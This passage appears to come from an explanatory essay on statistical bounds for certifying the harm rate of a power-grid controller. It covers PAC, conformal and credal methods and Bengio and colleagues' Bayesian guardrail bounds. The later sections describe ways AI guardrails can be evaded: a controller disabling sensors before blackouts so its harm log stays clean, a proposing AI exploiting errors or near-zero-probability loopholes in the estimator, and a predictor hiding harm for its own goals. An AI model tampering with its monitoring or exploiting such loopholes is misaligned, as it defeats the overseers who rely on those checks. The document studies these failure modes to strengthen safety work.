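With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the data, every candidate with a clean record has a harm rate of at most $\epsilon$. In "probably approximately correct" (PAC), "probably" refers to $1-\delta$ and "approximately" to $\epsilon$. For the 1,000 settings, the 95% bound is 0.33%, which is above the true rate of 0.2%.

The extra term grows slowly with the number of candidates, but some sets of candidates are enormous. A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With fewer than 22 million clean trials, the bound is above 1 and is *vacuous*, meaning it rules nothing out. Engineers can avoid the extra term by testing the chosen controller again on fresh data, for which the rule of three is valid.

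*PAC-Bayes* bounds bring back a prior but give it a much weaker role. In the simplest relative of these bounds, the engineers give each candidate $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data. They then divide the permitted error probability $\delta$ among the candidates in proportion to their weights, so a candidate with a clean record has the bound

$$\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

After a million clean trials, a candidate with a prior weight of one half has a 95% bound of $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$. With a prior weight of one in a million, the bound would be $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$. Both bounds are valid, so a poor prior makes the bound looser but not false. By contrast, a credible bound can be far too low if the prior gives a dangerous hypothesis too little weight.

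PAC-Bayes bounds proper apply to a controller drawn at random from a distribution $Q$, which the engineers may choose after seeing the data. If every candidate that $Q$ can select has a clean record, one standard version limits the average harm rate to

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}.$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from the prior, grows as the engineers move weight towards candidates they originally thought unlikely. The prior must not depend on the data. If the engineers adjust it after seeing which candidates did well, the guarantee no longer holds.

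### A guarantee on average

*Conformal risk control* also dispenses with a prior, but it limits the average loss in the next case instead of bounding an unknown rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a system with an adjustable level of caution $\lambda$. For the grid controller, this could be the amount of generating capacity it keeps in reserve. Each of $n$ past cases has a loss $L_i(\lambda)$, which is at most $B$ and never increases as $\lambda$ rises. The engineers choose the least cautious setting that satisfies

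$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \cdots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The expected loss in the next case is then at most $\alpha$. The proof requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. This makes the next case equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ losses. The engineers cannot see its loss, so they allow for the largest possible loss, $B$.

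If a blackout counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, that allowance alone contributes $1/(n+1)$. The target $\alpha$ must be at least this large, so the method needs about $1/\alpha$ cases, a condition noted in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). For $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, it needs about a million cases, even if none contains a blackout. With fewer, the engineers have to use the most cautious setting. Laplace's rule of succession gives nearly the same figure, $1/(n+2)$, after $n$ harm-free trials.

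The requirement is a third of that under the rule of three because the guarantee is weaker. The guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the next case, so an unlucky calibration can leave a system above the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels. They calibrated it on 1,000 images, tested it on 781 others, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the miss rate exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

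The guarantee also requires that more caution never increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. The condition is doubtful for a grid, since disconnecting customers to relieve one line could overload another. The engineers can restore the guarantee by assigning each setting the highest loss found at that setting or any more cautious one. If the loss often rises with caution, however, the result may be too conservative to use.

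Researchers are still developing the method. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) applies it to controllers built from requirements written in ordinary language, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives less conservative rules with the same guarantee.

### When the environment changes

| Bound | Random | Fixed | What 95% or $1-\delta$ counts | Assumption about the data |
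|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | The harm rate, as a matter of belief | The observed data | Posterior weight on rates within the bound | The prior is acceptable and the hypotheses describe how the data arise |
| Confidence | The data | The harm rate | Samples for which the bound holds | Independent trials at a constant rate |
| PAC | The data | The candidates and their harm rates | Samples for which the bound holds for every clean candidate | Independent trials from the distribution met in use |
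| PAC-Bayes | The data | The candidates, their harm rates and the prior | Samples for which the bound holds for every choice of $Q$ | The same as for PAC |
| Conformal risk control | The past cases and the next one | The loss function and the range of settings | Nothing, since $\alpha$ limits an average | Exchangeable cases |

None of the last four guarantees necessarily holds if the environment changes. Suppose one test year in 100 had a heat wave and the true overall harm rate was below $10^{-6}$. All the harm could have come from heat waves, at a rate of up to $10^{-4}$ in those years. If heat waves then occur in one year in five, the overall rate could reach $2 \times 10^{-5}$. In general, if no condition becomes more than $k$ times as common as in testing, the rate rises by at most a factor of $k$. There is no such limit for a condition that never occurred in testing.

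A new controller can change its own environment, because its commands affect which states the grid enters. Records collected under the old controller may therefore include none of the cascades in hypothesis C. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an extension to changed conditions, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) develops one for non-exchangeable data. But someone still has to supply information about how the new conditions relate to the old ones. A Bayesian can treat a change as another hypothesis, as the engineers do with clustered faults in hypothesis B. The resulting bound accounts for the change, but the Bayesian has to decide how likely the change is.

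### Where credible and confidence bounds agree

With enough data, credible and confidence bounds usually converge. The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* gives conditions for this. Roughly, the model must be correct and smooth with a fixed number of parameters, the true parameter value must not lie at the edge of its possible range, and the prior must give some weight to values near it. The posterior then approaches a bell curve centred on the best-fitting value, and a 95% credible region covers the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

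When harms are rare, the theorem's agreement between credible and confidence bounds requires many observed harms, not just many trials. After $n$ trials without harm, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95% credible bound of about $1.9/n$, while the confidence bound is $3/n$ (the rule of three). After 100 harms, the two bounds differ by only half a percent. The uniform prior gives a bound close to $3/n$ even with no harms, but this is a coincidence of that prior, not an effect of the theorem. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, also warn that methods based on large-sample theory can mislead when samples are small.

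### Satellites that look safer when the tracking is worse

A well-known example of disagreement comes from satellite operations. When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, operators compute the probability that they will collide, given noisy measurements of their paths. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, examined the odd fact that worse tracking data can lower this probability. Engineers call this *probability dilution*. (It has nothing to do with *dilation*, the widening of an event's probability range whichever outcome of an observation occurs.)

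Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reduce the problem to two dimensions. The satellites collide if they pass within 2 units of each other. Measurement errors on each axis follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the prior is flat over all relative positions. If the measured separation is zero, the posterior probability of a collision is

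$$1 - e^{-2/\sigma^2}.$$

This is 86% when $\sigma$ is 1, 2% when it is 10, and 0.005% when it is 200. NASA's collision-avoidance programme acts when the probability exceeds 0.01%. When $\sigma$ is 200, no measurement could trigger an alarm, even one that showed a direct hit.

Cunen and colleagues simulated satellites that were 1.99 units apart, just close enough to collide. As the noise increased, the Bayesian posterior probability of a miss rose. Their alternative, a *confidence distribution*, summarizes the confidence bounds at every level. It gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only 5% of the simulated data sets. In one case, with a measured separation of 5 and $\sigma$ at 2.5, the posterior probability of a collision was just under 5%, but the confidence in a collision was 22%, which is how often satellites exactly 2 units apart would produce a measured separation of at least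 5.

Balch and colleagues proved that some version of this problem affects every method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution over a continuous range of parameter values. According to their *false confidence theorem*, for any probability below 100%, such as 99%, and any frequency below 100%, there is a false hypothesis to which the method gives at least that probability at least that often. The proof uses the hypothesis that the parameter lies outside a tiny ball around its true value. This hypothesis is false, but a smooth posterior gives the ball so little probability that it almost always gives the hypothesis a high probability.

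*An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) says that some hypotheses with false confidence may matter in practice, although their mere existence is no cause for alarm. Nobody wants to test a hypothesis built around the unknown truth, for example. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, shows that the problem affects a broad class of hypotheses that say a parameter lies *outside* a convex region, including "no collision". In one of his examples, a flat prior always gives a posterior probability above 60% to a false hypothesis about the length of a two-dimensional vector. Simple hypotheses about whether a quantity is above or below a limit are generally safe in the models researchers have studied.

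The theorem requires a continuous range of hypotheses, so it doesn't apply to the engineers' list of three. It could apply to a realistic grid model, in which line loads and relay settings take continuous values. If a cascade occurs only under a particular combination of these values, the dangerous region is small, like the region in which satellites collide. Noisier sensors would then spread the posterior over a wider area and could lower the computed probability of harm, so a controller might pass because its engineers had measured the grid badly.

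### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can answer that the low probability is correct. Most poorly tracked satellites miss each other, because space is large and satellites are small. Commenters on the online essay *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* illustrated this with a lottery, in which someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's numbers can still safely predict that they won't win. If operators know only that two satellites will pass somewhere near each other, they have little reason to expect a collision, and firing the thrusters could as easily cause a collision as prevent one.

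The reply also questions the theorem's standard of success, which is defined over repeated data with the truth held fixed, whereas an operator has one set of data and doesn't know the truth. Liu and colleagues show that if the true values really come from the prior, Bayesian conclusions are reliable on average over those values and the data. They treat false confidence as a case of a wrong prior, because a fixed truth amounts to a prior with all its weight on one point, and no spread-out prior matches that. Martin instead blames the use of probability itself, because the theorem holds for every prior. They agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a method should have to work for each possible truth or only on average.

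The reply is hard to fault when the prior matches a known frequency, as in a lottery. A flat prior over grid parameters has no such support, and the weight it gives to the dangerous region depends on how the engineers described the parameters. Liu and colleagues recommend adjusting credible regions until they have the stated coverage whatever the true values are, at least when an analyst chose the prior for convenience. The adjusted regions are reliable under every prior, provided the model of the data is right.

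Satellite operators have practical reasons to keep the Bayesian figure. Balch and colleagues suggested drawing a region of uncertainty around each satellite and manoeuvring if the regions overlap. In *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Hejduk and Snow (2024) applied a version of this rule to NASA's records from 2018 to 2023. The table shows the alarms the rule would have raised half a day before the closest approach.

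| Alarms per satellite per year | Collision probability above 1 in 10,000 | Overlapping regions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest altitude 600–800 km | 1 | 75 |
| Lowest altitude 350–500 km | 8 | 248 |

Hejduk and Snow consider the second column more than operators could handle, particularly as they estimate that about nine in ten of the objects that could destroy a satellite are too small to track anyway. A milder remedy is to replace a diluted probability with the highest value it could take at any noise level, which would add about one alarm a year in the higher band and four in the lower. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, a 2019 conference paper, had concluded that operators should treat diluted probabilities like any others when deciding whether to act. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) finds that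 the usual probability is biased downwards, but that its own calibrated alternative raises more false alarms on NASA's data.

### Inferential models

Martin's own solution is an *inferential model*, which replaces the single probability for each hypothesis with a lower and an upper probability, calculated from the data without a prior. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews the current version, which has two steps.

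First, it scores each possible parameter value by how well it explains the data. For a harm rate $x$ and data $D$, the score $\rho(D, x)$ is the probability of the data under $x$ divided by their probability under the best-fitting rate. Second, it asks how often a rate of $x$ would produce data $D'$ with a score as low as the one observed:

$$\pi(x) = P_x\{\rho(D', x) \le \rho(D, x)\}.$$

This is the *plausibility* of $x$. The upper probability of a hypothesis is the highest plausibility of any value it allows, and its lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of its negation. Because the method takes a maximum instead of adding weights, a small region can be as plausible as a large one.

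After three million harm-free system-years, the inferential model gives the hypothesis that the grid's harm rate is at most $10^{-6}$ an upper probability of 1 and a lower probability of just under 0.95. The lower probability reaches 0.95 at about 3.1 million. This is slightly more data than the rule of three requires, because the model's score also counts surprisingly many harms as evidence against a rate. For the simplified satellite problem, the model agrees with Cunen and colleagues' confidence distribution.

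Martin proves that the method gives a false hypothesis a lower probability above $1-\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. A method that always answered "between 0 and 1" would also meet this standard, so he requires the method to learn as much as possible from the data as well. The proof assumes that the statistical model is correct, so this guarantee too may not hold if the environment changes. The version he reviews also assumes no prior information, so engineers could not use what they know about grids, although Martin mentions recent work on including partial prior information.

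### Which error should a certifier control?

An agency that licenses hundreds of systems has good reason to want a procedure that is rarely wrong, because the agency can state the error rate in advance and developers can't improve their chances by choosing a favourable prior. But as the 1,000 designs showed, a procedure can have a low error rate even when most of the certificates it issues are false. A utility deciding about one controller needs the best-supported belief about that controller, and it will never have three million system-years of data.

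A certifier who uses a Bayesian figure can still check how the resulting rule would treat a dangerous system. Hejduk and Snow describe such a check for satellites, in which analysts assume a direct hit and calculate how often the tracking data would raise an alarm. For the grid, the regulator could assume that hypothesis C is true and calculate how often her rule would license the controller. If C starts with a weight of 0.01, the predictive probability falls to the limit after about 2,400 harm-free system-years, and a controller of the kind C describes has a 9% chance of running that long without causing harm. If C starts with a weight of 0.0001, the predictive probability is already below the limit, so the rule would license every controller of that kind without further testing. The regulator's only protection against C would then be the judgement that it is very unlikely.

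## Bounding harm by the most cautious plausible hypothesis

A regulator worried about hypothesis C may want a bound on the probability of harm that holds whichever hypothesis is true, however unlikely C seems. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives such bounds from a Bayesian posterior.

In a paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise members whose theories of the world all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. When someone proposes an action, each member estimates the probability that it will cause harm. The average of these estimates can be far too low if the correct member is in the minority, but the highest is always at least as high as the correct member's. In practice some theories are much more plausible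 than others, so the method uses posterior weights to decide which theories' harm estimates to take seriously.

The bound is meant for a *guardrail*, a check that runs while an AI system operates and rejects any action whose computed probability of harm is above a threshold. The bound therefore applies to one action at a time. The grid examples below treat running the controller for another year as a single action so that the earlier harm rates still apply.

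### Independent data

Let $D_t$ be the first $t$ observations, $T^*$ the true hypothesis and $x$ the proposed action with its circumstances. For each hypothesis, multiply its posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts. The cautious hypothesis $\tilde{T}$ is the one with the largest product:

$$\tilde{T} = \arg\max_T \; P(T \mid D_t)\, P(H \mid T, x).$$

Suppose the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the hypotheses are countable and all predict different distributions, and the true one has a positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues prove that from some sample size $N$ onwards,

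$$P(H \mid T^*, x) \le P(H \mid \tilde{T}, x).$$

The bound holds because, with enough independent data, the true hypothesis $T^*$ ends up with more weight than any rival. $\tilde{T}$ therefore has no more weight than $T^*$. Its product of weight and harm probability is at least as large, so its harm probability must be at least as large too.

With the engineers' weights, the products are $9 \times 10^{-9}$ for A, $9.99 \times 10^{-8}$ for B and $1.00 \times 10^{-7}$ for C. C's product is slightly larger than B's, so the bound is C's harm rate, $10^{-3}$. After two more harm-free system-years, B's product is the largest, and the bound drops to $10^{-6}$. If C is true, the new bound is a thousand times too low. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the engineers have not reached $N$.

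The theorem gives no value for $N$, and the engineers can't work it out without knowing which hypothesis is true. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true hypothesis against a rival by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If blackouts are the only evidence, C, if true, would need about 1,200 system-years at that average rate to overtake its rivals, while B, if true, would need about 600,000 to overtake A. Years without a blackout only lower C's weight, so C cannot take the lead until at least one blackout has occurred. Records of smaller faults might separate the hypotheses sooner.

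### Why the true hypothesis keeps some weight

A controller's data are not independent, because its commands affect what it observes next. For dependent data, each hypothesis assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations. The true hypothesis may never dominate the posterior, since a rival could make the same predictions about all future observations. But the true hypothesis is unlikely to lose nearly all its posterior probability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) used this fact in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for a program that learns to imitate a demonstrator, and Bengio and colleagues later adapted the argument to harm.

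The argument follows the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight, $W_t = 1/P(T^* \mid D_t)$, which grows as the weight shrinks. Let $p_T(z)$ be the probability that hypothesis $T$ gives to the next observation $z$, given the data so far. By Bayes' rule,

$$W_{t+1} = W_t \, \frac{\sum_T P(T \mid D_t)\, p_T(z)}{p_{T^*}(z)}.$$

To find the expected value, multiply by the probability that $z$ really occurs, which is $p_{T^*}(z)$, and sum over $z$. The denominator cancels:

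$$E[W_{t+1} \mid D_t] \le W_t \sum_T P(T \mid D_t) \sum_z p_T(z) = W_t.$$

(The sign is $\le$ because the expectation leaves out observations that the true hypothesis rules out.) A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value.

Suppose C is true and the engineers gave it a prior weight of 0.001, with 0.0999 on B and the rest on A. $W$ starts at 1,000. If the first system-year passes without a blackout, which has probability 0.999, C loses a little weight and $W$ rises to about 1,001. If there is a blackout, which has probability 0.001, C gains a great deal of weight and $W$ falls to about 1.1. The average of $W$ after the year is still 1,000.

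*Ville's inequality* says that a supermartingale that is never negative has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare $W$ to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold, you could buy, wait for the rise and make money on average. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

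$$P(T^* \mid D_t) \ge \delta\, P(T^*) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

If C is true and $\delta = 0.01$, C's weight has at least a 99% probability of never falling below $10^{-5}$. The grid would have to run for about 4,600 system-years without a blackout to lower the weight from 0.001 to that level, and the probability of such a run is 1% if C is true.

The inequality cannot be tightened much in general. In one of the paper's examples, the true hypothesis gives the first observation a probability of $\delta$, a rival gives it a probability of 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis falls to roughly $\delta$ times its prior weight and stays there.

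### Two bounds for dependent data

The simpler bound follows in one step. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every time and every action,

$$P(H \mid T^*, x) \le \max_T \frac{P(T \mid D_t)\, P(H \mid T, x)}{\delta\, P(T^*)}.$$

The true hypothesis is one of those in the maximum, and its own term is already at least $P(H \mid T^*, x)$, because its weight is at least $\delta P(T^*)$. (With infinitely many hypotheses, the paper writes a supremum.)

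This bound is weak. With a prior weight of 0.001 on the truth and $\delta = 0.01$, it multiplies the largest product by 100,000. Even if the engineers were practically certain of A, whose harm rate is $10^{-8}$, their bound would be $10^{-3}$. In other cases the bound can be above 1.

The stronger bound removes the multiplier by leaving out implausible hypotheses. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Call the result $K_\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta P(T^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true hypothesis is always in $K_\alpha$, since its weight stays above $\alpha$ and the combined weight is never more than 1. Therefore

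$$P(H \mid T^*, x) \le \max_{T \in K_\alpha} P(H \mid T, x).$$

In the same example, $\alpha$ must be below $10^{-5}$. The engineers have to keep C, which sets the bound at $10^{-3}$, until about 4,600 harm-free system-years have reduced C's weight below $\alpha$. The bound then falls to B's harm rate, $10^{-6}$.

### The guarantee's own chance of failure

The bound of $10^{-6}$ comes with a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, and a regulator has to count that chance as part of the risk. If $b$ is the highest computed bound at which the guardrail permits an action, and harm could be certain whenever the guarantee fails, the most she can claim is

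$$P(\text{harm}) \le b + \delta.$$

For an overall limit of $10^{-6}$, $\delta$ itself must be below $10^{-6}$. The table shows the downside of such a small $\delta$ when the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.001.

| $\delta$ | $\alpha$ must be below | Multiplier in the weak bound | Harm-free system-years before C drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^5$ | 4,600 |
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^6$ | 6,900 |
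| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-9}$ | $10^9$ | 13,800 |

The stronger bound copes with a small $\delta$ fairly well, because C's weight falls exponentially as harm-free years accumulate. The weak bound becomes useless.

A controller that acts every minute takes 525,600 actions a year, and $b$ applies to each of them. If the regulator allots half of the $10^{-6}$ to these actions, $b$ has to be about $10^{-12}$. She needs to count $\delta$ only once, because the guarantee holds at all times simultaneously.

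A larger $\delta$ is acceptable if something else limits harm when the guarantee fails. Suppose a backup system that doesn't rely on the world model would fail to prevent a blackout in at most one in 10,000 such cases. The second term becomes $\delta \times 10^{-4}$, so $\delta = 0.001$ would add at most $10^{-7}$ to the risk. But the engineers would have to establish, without using the world model, that the backup is this reliable in conditions the model has misjudged.

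### Exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a small simulated *bandit*, a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible reward vectors. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and each reward is this average plus random noise. The agent starts with equal weights on all the vectors, updates them after every reward, and tends to choose arms it expects to give high rewards.

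If a reward exceeds a set level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. They compared four kinds of guardrail:

| Harm probability the guardrail uses | Result |
|---|---|
| The true one, which a real guardrail could not know | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
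| The posterior average | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds, and generally less reward than with the true probability |
| That of the cautious hypothesis from the independent-data theorem | Very conservative, although the theorem's assumptions did not hold |
| The highest in $K_\alpha$ | Rejected almost everything when $\alpha$ was near 0 and very little when it was near 1 |

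Explosions at a threshold of 0.1 are unsurprising even when the guardrail uses the true world model. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. For middling values of $\alpha$, the $K_\alpha$ guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious rule gives a better trade-off between safety and reward than posterior averaging.

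In a separate test, the agent chose arms uniformly at random, with no guardrail and no explosions to end an episode. Each reward vector had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee once $\alpha$ is above about 0.001. The computed bound still exceeded the true harm probability much more often than the theorem required. This high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, for which an overestimate matters less. When an action's true harm probability was 0.5 and $\alpha$ was large, the bound was usually too low. Validation based on how often a guardrail's bound holds should therefore check the most harmful actions separately.

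The experiment also gave the method two advantages it would not have on a power grid. The hidden vector came from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, and there were only 1,024 weights, few enough for a computer to update exactly.

### A Bayesian calculation with a frequency guarantee

The weights in these bounds come from Bayes' rule, but $1-\delta$ is the rate at which the bound holds over repeated draws of the data, as in a confidence bound. The prior does not have to express anyone's belief, as long as it gives the true hypothesis enough weight. In this respect the result resembles a PAC-Bayes bound.

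Statisticians use the same device to build *confidence sequences*. These are series of confidence sets for which, with at least a stated probability, every set contains the truth, so an analyst can check the data as often as she likes and stop at any time. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) constructs one by applying Ville's inequality to the prior weight of the true parameter divided by its posterior weight, which is $W_t/W_0$ in the notation above. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) calls its version "prior-robust", meaning that a poor prior makes the sets wider but the same coverage guarantee still holds.

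After 4,600 harm-free system-years, C has a posterior weight of $10^{-5}$, so a Bayesian who accepts the prior thinks there is one chance in 100,000 that C is true and the bound of $10^{-6}$ is wrong. She puts next year's probability of a blackout at about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ and sees no need for more testing. The frequency guarantee differs from this ordinary Bayesian claim because it is based on the chance of seeing a record this good if C is true, which is 1%. The two figures are consistent, because multiplying C's prior weight of 0.001 by 0.01 gives $10^{-5}$.

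The frequency guarantee suits the regulator who wanted protection against C. If she waits until C has dropped out of $K_\alpha$ before licensing, a controller of the kind C describes has at most a $\delta$ chance of getting a license. Under the rule based on predictive probability, that chance was 9% or 100%, depending on the prior.

### How much weight does the truth have?

To choose $\alpha$, the engineers need a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, but they don't know which hypothesis is true. With three hypotheses they can use the smallest weight, but with infinitely many there is no smallest weight, because the weights must add up to 1.

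Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the assumption as a sufficiently broad prior, but a broader prior makes the bound worse. Consider a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. A true hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits, which is very little for a model of a power grid, has a weight of about $10^{-301}$. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\alpha$ must be below about $10^{-303}$, and C would then stay in $K_\alpha$ for some 690,000 harm-free system-years instead of 4,600. $K_\alpha$ could also fill up with strange hypotheses that predict disaster from harmless actions.

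The true hypothesis might have zero weight, since no simulation matches a grid exactly. With independent data, the harm bound would then apply to the closest hypothesis, which may understate the risk. Bengio and colleagues suggest that bounds for partial theories might remove the need for one complete and correct model. People reason this way when they cautiously consider what could go wrong without describing the whole world, but nobody has yet proved such a bound for partial theories.

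### Harm and recorded harm

Data about harm come from some recording process, such as a log of blackouts. Suppose two hypotheses differ only in what a log entry means. Under $T^*$, it means that a blackout occurred, while under $T^\dagger$ it means only that the monitoring system recorded one. The two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the monitoring works, so no amount of data collected under that condition changes their relative weights.

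If the monitoring fails, the data can favour the wrong hypothesis. Suppose a cascade cuts power to the sensors and the log records "no blackout". $T^\dagger$ predicted that entry and $T^*$ did not, so Bayes' rule shifts weight to $T^\dagger$, perhaps by a lot. If a controller disabled its sensors before every blackout, its log would show no blackouts, and the posterior would increasingly favour a hypothesis under which disabling sensors is a good way to avoid "harm".

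Bengio and colleagues offer a partial defence. Both hypotheses are in $K_\alpha$ at every time before the first recording failure, with a probability that approaches 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks. If tampering with the log counts as harm under $T^*$, the maximum over $K_\alpha$ reflects this, and the guardrail can reject the first act of tampering. It would have to succeed every time, because once the log is corrupt, the true meaning of harm no longer generates the data and the theorem no longer applies to it. The defence also assumes that the engineers gave $T^*$ a reasonable prior weight. The paper leaves for future work how to build a process that supplies information about harm.

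### Computing the bound

The theorems assume an oracle that provides the exact posterior, and building one is much of the difficulty. Random draws from the posterior can easily miss a hypothesis with a weight just above $10^{-5}$, even though the bound may depend entirely on that hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that $K_\alpha$ is much harder to approximate than the posterior itself. They hope to train neural networks to estimate posteriors and to search for cautious hypotheses quickly enough to check actions as they arise.

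Such networks make errors, and an AI system that proposes actions might learn to find them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a guardrail called Scientist AI, describes one such loophole. If an action assumes a situation to which the model assigns zero probability, the action's probability of harm is undefined. If the situation is merely very improbable, the computed value may be numerically unstable. The paper suggests rejecting any proposal that assumes a situation whose probability is below a small threshold. How to correct conservatively for errors in general remains an open problem.

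Two more open problems in the 2024 paper concern how the guardrail uses a good posterior. The first is that some simple hypotheses that fit any amount of data may treat harmless actions as harmful, and nobody has bounded how much this would hamper the system. A mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help. The second is how to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into an event with a probability. The proposed solution is to keep a distribution over possible interpretations instead of asking people to label huge numbers of examples.

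Bengio considers it an advantage that better approximations require more computing power, not unlimited data. Safety could then improve as computers do, whereas many people fear the opposite. More computing power brings the estimate closer to the posterior that the prior and data imply, but it cannot add a hypothesis that the engineers left out or correct a false log.

### LawZero's later work

Bengio is now co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a neutral estimator that checks the output of an idea generator. The main theoretical follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), examines whether training could produce a predictor that hides harm in pursuit of its own goals.

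The 2026 paper doesn't cite the 2024 bounds. Its guardrail uses the predictor's estimate of the posterior probability of harm, which averages over hypotheses, instead of looking for the most cautious plausible one. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with staying silent, by more than a threshold.

The central theorem limits the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor to at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. It groups the possible predictors by their distance from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction in any group. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated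 errors and training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They also say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. So the theorem does not yet give regulators a numerical limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor.

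It also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate over a whole deployment if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. A limit on each answer doesn't guarantee this. If every release raised the log-odds of a blackout by 0.001 and the increases added up, a year of decisions made every minute would raise them by more than 500, enough to turn a one-in-a-million chance into near certainty.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says its safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor, among other things. The paper also says it only partly solves the problem of getting a model to reveal everything it knows.

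The 2024 theorems bound harm under the true hypothesis but assume an exact posterior. The 2026 paper allows for imperfect predictors but measures danger by the posterior, which may itself be wrong. If C is true and the posterior gives it a weight of 0.0001, a predictor that reports a blackout probability of $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ is perfectly honest in the 2026 paper's sense, although the real probability is almost 5,000 times higher.

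## The worst case over a set of probabilities

The stronger of Bengio and colleagues' bounds is the highest probability of harm under any plausible hypothesis. An upper probability is also a maximum, but over the distributions in a credal set. If the upper probability of a blackout is at most $10^{-6}$, then the probability of a blackout is at most $10^{-6}$ under every distribution in the set. The bound doesn't indicate how likely each distribution is to be right, because a credal set doesn't weight its distributions.

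The worst-case probability of harm over the grid engineers' credal set was ten times the regulator's limit because the set included a distribution that gave hypothesis C a weight of 0.01. None of the engineers had to think that weight likely, since a single distribution above the limit is enough to put the worst case above it.

Upper probabilities add differently from ordinary ones. If blackouts and transformer fires each have an upper probability of $10^{-6}$, the upper probability of at least one of them is at most $2 \times 10^{-6}$, but it may be lower, because the distribution that makes blackouts most likely may make fires unlikely. A regulator can therefore add separately calculated bounds without understating the total.

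### A price for insurance or an unknown probability

De Finetti's bettor has one fair price, at which she will either buy or sell a bet. The statistician Peter Walley allowed the buying and selling prices to differ. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his approach. The lower probability of an event is the highest price you would pay for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens. The upper probability is the lowest price at which you would sell that ticket, which amounts to selling insurance against the event. For a policy that pays £1 million after a blackout, the engineers would pay up to 21p and charge at least £10, and they would rather not trade at prices in between.

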